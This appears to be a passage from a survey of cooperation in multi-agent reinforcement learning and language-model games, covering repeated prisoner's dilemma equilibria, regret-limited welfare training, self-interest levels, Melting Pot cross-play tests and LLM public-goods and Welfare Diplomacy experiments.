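An agent that always cooperates fails the safety requirement in the prisoner's dilemma, where the security level is 1. But an agent that always defects meets all three requirements if the class of opponents contains only those that choose their actions with fixed probabilities. Defecting is the best response to each of these opponents and guarantees a payoff of at least 1, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the single-round game. If the class includes Tit-for-Tat, always defecting no longer meets the requirements, because the best response to Tit-for-Tat averages 3. Powers and Shoham let the evaluator choose the class, though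 their proof that their own algorithm meets the requirements covers only opponents with fixed probabilities.

Powers and Shoham's algorithm begins by bullying its opponent, committing to the strategy that would have the highest payoff if the opponent gave in. It watches how the opponent reacts and then settles on a longer-term strategy. If its average payoff falls below the security level, it switches to the strategy that guarantees that level. In a tournament covering many kinds of games, it got higher payoffs than the other algorithms against every opponent except itself. A pure bully did better against it because it always gave in to the bully. In self-play, a learner called Hyper-Q did slightly better because it sometimes found high-welfare outcomes that Powers and Shoham's algorithm does not consider. The compatibility requirement gives an algorithm no reason to look for such outcomes.

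### How repetition makes cooperation stable

When agents meet repeatedly, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be an equilibrium. Suppose that both agents cooperate until one defects, and that each responds to a defection by defecting forever. An agent that always cooperates then earns 3 in every round, which is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$ with discount factor $\gamma$. An agent that defects now earns 5 in this round and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

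$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{or} \quad 3 \ge 5 - 4\gamma, \quad \text{or} \quad \gamma \ge 0.5.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14, but with $\gamma = 0.4$, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 5.67. Waiting before defecting doesn't change the condition, because the agent faces the same comparison in every round. For other payoffs, the threshold for $\gamma$ is $(T-R)/(T-P)$.

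The argument holds only if the horizon is uncertain or infinite. If both agents know which round is the last, both defect in it because neither can be punished afterwards. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, a defection in the previous round also goes unpunished, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Repetition thus gives the prisoner's dilemma a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, but it also creates many others. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, shows that sufficiently patient agents can sustain in equilibrium any average payoffs that the game's outcomes can produce, provided every agent gets more than the others could hold it to. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner can hold an agent to 1. The threat of permanent defection can therefore support all of the following patterns.

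| Repeated pattern | Average payoffs | Total | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | yes |
| Both cooperate, then only the column agent defects | 1.5, 4 | 5.5 | yes |
| Both cooperate, then both defect | 2, 2 | 4 | no |
| Both always defect | 1, 1 | 2 | no |

We therefore learn little about welfare from showing that learners have reached an equilibrium of the repeated game. If we also require Pareto optimality, we rule out the last two patterns, but the column agent can still take most of the gains.

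*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) also describes a game with both good and bad equilibria. The game adapts Diplomacy, a board game of conquest and negotiation, so that players earn points for territory they hold without using it to support an army. The paper proves that, in a simplified version, all players disarming together can be an equilibrium in any year except one near the end of the game, because the others would seize the territory of anyone who deviated. Disarming earlier always dominates disarming later, so the worst of these equilibria is the one in which everyone waits until the final year.

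### Maximising welfare under a limit on regret

Instead of hoping that learners settle on a good equilibrium, a designer can build the choice into training. Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-Actor-Critic*, train agents to maximise total welfare while limiting how much each could gain by switching actions. The method aims for a correlated equilibrium, the kind in which a shared signal can recommend an action to each agent and nobody gains by disobeying. It works as follows:

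1. A critic with access to every agent's information estimates $Q_i(s, a)$, the future return of agent $i$ if the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$.
2. For each alternative action $a_i'$, it also estimates how much agent $i$ would have gained by switching while the others kept their actions: $\max\big(0,\ Q_i(s, (a_i', a_{-i})) - Q_i(s, a)\big)$. The critic predicts these regrets for all alternatives at once, which avoids replaying the game for each one.
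3. The algorithm combines an agent's regrets into one number, $M_i$, the square root of the sum of their squares, averaged over play. It then adjusts the policies to raise $\sum_i Q_i$ while keeping $M_i$ at or below 0.15 for every agent.
4. A penalty weight $\alpha_i$ enforces the limit. After each update, the algorithm replaces it with $\max\big(0,\ \alpha_i + \eta(M_i - 0.15)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The weight grows while the agent's regret is above the limit and shrinks once it is below.

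During an initial warm-up, the agents explore almost at random and the penalty is off, because the critic cannot estimate regrets for actions that no agent has tried. The penalty then applies and the randomness declines. The policies also favour actions with high accumulated regret.

Limiting each agent's regret separately need not make outcomes fairer. Lee and colleagues expect it to, because an agent that gives way to another has high regret, but their own version of Chicken is a counterexample. If only the row agent defects, it gets 4 and the column agent gets 1. The column agent has no regret, because it would get 0 by defecting too. If neither defects, each gets 3 but could gain 1 by defecting. In a single round, the limit therefore permits the unequal outcome and rules out the equal one, even though the equal one has the higher total.

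The limit is also stricter than the equilibrium condition, because $M_i$ includes the gains an agent missed but not the losses it avoided. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, $M_i$ is about 1.08 even at the equilibrium.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the method reached mutual cooperation, while MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for training groups of agents, tended towards mutual defection. Mutual cooperation has a regret of 2 in a single round, so agents can cooperate within the regret limit only if defecting would lower their payoffs enough in later rounds.

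The hardest test was a version of Harvest. The table shows averages and standard deviations over five training runs. It includes a second comparison method, QMIX, which builds a team's value from the agents' individual values.

| Method | Total reward | Gini | Total × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Actor-Critic | 134.3 ± 3.5 | 0.26 | 99.4 ± 2.7 |
| MAPPO | 116.6 ± 8.0 | 0.18 | 95.5 ± 7.6 |
| QMIX | 94.5 ± 25.1 | 0.40 | 59.3 ± 18.3 |

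Phi-Actor-Critic clearly had the highest total, but MAPPO divided its rewards more equally. The difference between the two methods in the last column is small compared with the variation between runs. None of these columns shows whether either method's outcome was Pareto optimal.

In Tag, a pursuit game, the criteria conflict more sharply. MAPPO's average reward was 227.7 and Phi-Actor-Critic's was only 12.6. Lee and colleagues favour Phi-Actor-Critic, their own method, because its regret was less than half of MAPPO's and far more evenly spread, but an evaluator who cares about total welfare would choose MAPPO. Removing the penalty for exceeding the regret limit changed Phi-Actor-Critic's results only slightly, lowering reward from 12.6 to 10.9 and raising regret from 482 to 510, so the experiment gives little evidence that the limit itself caused the differences from MAPPO.

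### How much self-interest a game tolerates

When learners fail to cooperate, the cause may be the game as well as the algorithm. The self-interest level measures how strongly a game's rewards discourage cooperation. It uses the reward exchange from the section on reference values, in which each agent keeps a fraction $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest $s$ at which every agent prefers to cooperate whatever the others do.

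In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose partner cooperates gets 3 by cooperating. If it defects, it earns 5 and keeps $5s$, and its partner has nothing to share. Cooperating is better if $5s < 3$, or $s < 0.6$. If the partner defects, an agent gets $5(1-s)$ from the partner by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better if $s < 0.8$. Both conditions hold when $s < 0.6$, so cooperation is dominant when each agent keeps less than 60% of its own reward. At exactly 60%, an agent with a cooperating partner is indifferent.

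The same calculation for the linear public-goods game gives $k/n$, the share of a contributed unit that returns to the contributor. With $k = 2$, four agents can each keep up to half of their own reward, but 64 agents can each keep only about 3%.

A learned game has no payoff table to solve, so Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training. They first train agents on their own rewards, adding one agent at a time, until the group behaves selfishly. They then lower $s$ in steps until the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total reached at any value of $s$. Starting from selfish policies makes the test harder because the agents have to abandon behavior that was previously rewarded.

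| Game | Agents | Estimated self-interest level |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Cleanup | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | not a social dilemma |

In Harvest, the average total rose from 295 apples when agents kept 33% of their reward to 540 when they kept 29%. At 29%, an apple that an agent picks is worth 2.5 times as much to it as an apple that another agent picks.

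The estimates depend on details of the procedure. For Cleanup, the test rejected 0.29 with a p-value of 0.06, using a cut-off of 0.10. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, the estimate would have been one step higher. Agents that started from policies learned alone, without a selfish phase, also came to cooperate at values of $s$ slightly above the estimated level, though more slowly. The estimated level is therefore closer to one that guarantees agents will escape selfish habits than to the minimum that cooperation requires.

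In Externality Mushrooms, agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and others that reward the group, and eating one kind makes more of that kind grow. Sharing rewards did not raise the group's total reward. Willis and colleagues found that even selfish agents generally earned more by eating mushrooms that benefit everyone, because more of those mushrooms grew and other agents later ate them. Agents trained from scratch in the full group did not learn this and earned low rewards. An evaluator who saw only those agents might have blamed the low rewards on the incentives, when the agents had failed to learn.

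### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Most of these results come from self-play. When agents share a reward, cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs, can reveal whether they rely on private conventions. In a mixed-motive game, an unfamiliar partner may also aim for a different outcome.

Melting Pot, a set of test environments, checks for both problems. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) separates the physical game from the agents in it. Researchers may train their agents, the focal population, in the game for as long as they like. All learning then stops, and the test adds a background population of agents that the focal agents have never met. In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. In visitor mode, they have to fit in with the habits of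 a majority they don't know. A third mode fills every place with copies of one policy to test what happens when everyone behaves that way.

The first version of Melting Pot had more than 80 test scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 games. Leibo and colleagues found that training agents on the group's total reward often made them less robust to unfamiliar agents than training them on their own reward. One plausible reason is that agents with a common reward never meet a partner that would exploit them during training.

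Agents with fixed roles also do worse in these tests, because each focal agent is drawn independently from the trained population. After reward exchange in Cleanup, one of Willis and colleagues' seven agents had become a full-time cleaner that picked no apples. If an evaluator fills seven places by drawing at random, with replacement, from seven policies like these, the chance of having no full-time cleaner is $(6/7)^7$, or 34%. A group of seven cleaners would keep the water clean but collect no apples. A division of labour that raises welfare in self-play can therefore fail when the group changes, unless agents can switch roles in response to the others.

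The main score is the average return of the focal agents alone. Agapiou and colleagues chose it over the total return of all agents because that total is always zero in zero-sum games. But a focal agent can score highly by exploiting the background agents, so they suggest also measuring the background agents' average return and how equally those agents share any benefit or harm. On the main score alone, a focal agent that earns 5 by defecting against a cooperating background agent ranks above one that earns 3 by cooperating with it.

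Loftin and colleagues consider populations whose members have low regret and cooperate well with each other. A newcomer may still be unable to cooperate with them. For example, members might begin each game with a coded sequence of moves and refuse to cooperate with anyone who gets it wrong, however capable and well-intentioned. The researchers prove that a newcomer can overcome this problem if it first watches members play with each other. It can then imitate them for long enough to establish cooperation, and afterwards commit to a strategy that gives its partner no reason to deviate.

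#### High welfare that one exploiter can destroy

Mukobi and colleagues used language models from 2023 to test cooperation and vulnerability together. In the full Welfare Diplomacy game, seven players control territories called supply centres, each of which can support one military unit. At the end of each year, a player earns one point for every centre it holds in excess of its units. Disarming therefore earns points, but leaves centres open to attack. Games lasted ten in-game years, and players could exchange messages before every move.

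Each model's score in self-play was the Nash product of the seven players' points per year, with a disagreement payoff of zero. GPT-4 scored highest, and Claude 2.0 also did better than random play, but several other models did not.

To test whether cooperation could survive an attack, the researchers built an exploiter. It played like GPT-4 until the other players had disarmed to a total of ten or fewer units, or until three years had passed. Then it switched to a conquest policy trained by reinforcement learning, and near the end it disarmed to collect points for the centres it had seized. The researchers measured how much more an exploiter scored than the same player did in ordinary self-play.

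A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The models disarmed next to aggressive neighbours, failed to organise a defence, and kept attributing peaceful motives to the attacker. Adding a second exploiter lowered the measured gain, because the two had to divide the conquered territory and the score was based on the less successful one's result. A better attacker might have gained more, so the measure may understate how vulnerable the models are. Each self-play condition had only five games, and each combination of exploiters had one.

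These models are long out of date, but the design still has an advantage over self-play alone because it shows whether the cooperative outcome would last if a player had a reason to break it. The equilibrium condition is supposed to guarantee that it would.

#### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

Newer models can fail in different ways. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games with five models. Each of the six players in a game starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses it with probability $p$, which the players know.

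If each member contributes a fair share of the target, which is 20 units, the group reaches the target exactly and each member keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each member keeps an expected $40(1-p)$ units. Contributing is therefore best for the group only when $p$ is above 0.5, and contributions are wasted when $p$ is 0.

The table shows results in self-play, averaged over eleven risk levels from 0 to 1 except in the first column. The last column gives the number of units a model contributed after its choices could no longer affect whether the group reached the target. It comes from games with five scripted partners that always contributed 0 or always contributed 4.

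| Model | Contribution at zero risk | Games reaching target | Payoff lost | Units wasted, partners give 0 / 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% | 0.1 / 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% | 12.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% | 11.1 / 16.2 |

Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but Grok's groups contributed nearly twice as much as necessary. When the risk is below 0.5, a group does better by not trying to reach the target, so a 100% success rate is not desirable. Every model except Grok contributed about as much at low positive risk as at high risk.

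With scripted partners, the models played exactly optimally in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of them the optimal contribution was the fair share. Gemini, for example, followed the best policy at high risk but did not adjust it to the risk. It would have scored perfectly on a test limited to high-risk self-play.

Another weakness appeared in mixed groups. Qwen usually contributed 2 per round and then nothing in the last round. A group of five copies of Gemini and one of Qwen would then collect 118 units, two short of the target, and such groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. At a risk of 0.9, this shortfall cuts Gemini's expected payoff from 20 to 2. Qwen's falls to 2.2, so Qwen does slightly better than its partners but leaves everyone, including itself, worse off. Groups of Claude Haiku or Grok could still reach the target with Qwen because they contributed more than necessary, which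 looks wasteful in self-play but can protect against an unreliable partner.

Contributions at zero risk may partly reflect obedience to the prompt, because the standard version said that the group "must" reach the target and did not tell players to maximise their own payoff. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku's contribution at zero risk fell to 0.3 and Gemini's to 1.4. But both still contributed about 20 at a risk of 0.1, where keeping everything has a much higher expected payoff. Only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from a low contribution at low risk (7.7) to the fair share at high risk (20.1). Strong risk aversion could explain contributions at low positive risk, but not the units that Qwen and Grok contributed after the outcome was settled. Some of that waste may have come from arithmetic errors, because the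 prompt did not show the running total.

### What a user wants and what a planner wants

Baumann distinguishes an individual's view of a social dilemma from a planner's. An individual wants an agent that serves its own goals, by winning its partner's cooperation or perhaps by exploiting the partner. A planner, such as a government, wants a good result for everyone. The individual and the planner can disagree about which agent is better even when they look at the same test results. The table gives long-run average payoffs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the tested agent's payoff first.

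| Tested agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Always defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If most partners cooperate unconditionally, a user earns the most with an agent that always defects, although defecting lowers the total payoff from 6 to 5. If most partners always defect, a user would choose either of the agents that earn 1. A planner who adds up the payoffs would instead choose the agent that gets exploited, because (0, 5) adds up to 5 and mutual defection to only 2.

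That last choice looks worse when partners can adapt, because they learn to defect against an agent that never retaliates. Du and colleagues therefore want agents that cooperate with like-minded partners but resist exploitation by others. Tit-for-Tat does both in this table, but its total is lower against partners that never change.

A planner can also change the incentives instead of the agent. If every agent keeps 55% of its own reward and gives the rest to its partner, cooperating yields a higher reward than defecting whether the partner cooperates (3 versus 2.75) or defects (2.25 versus 1). A selfish user and a planner would then both choose the agent that always cooperates.
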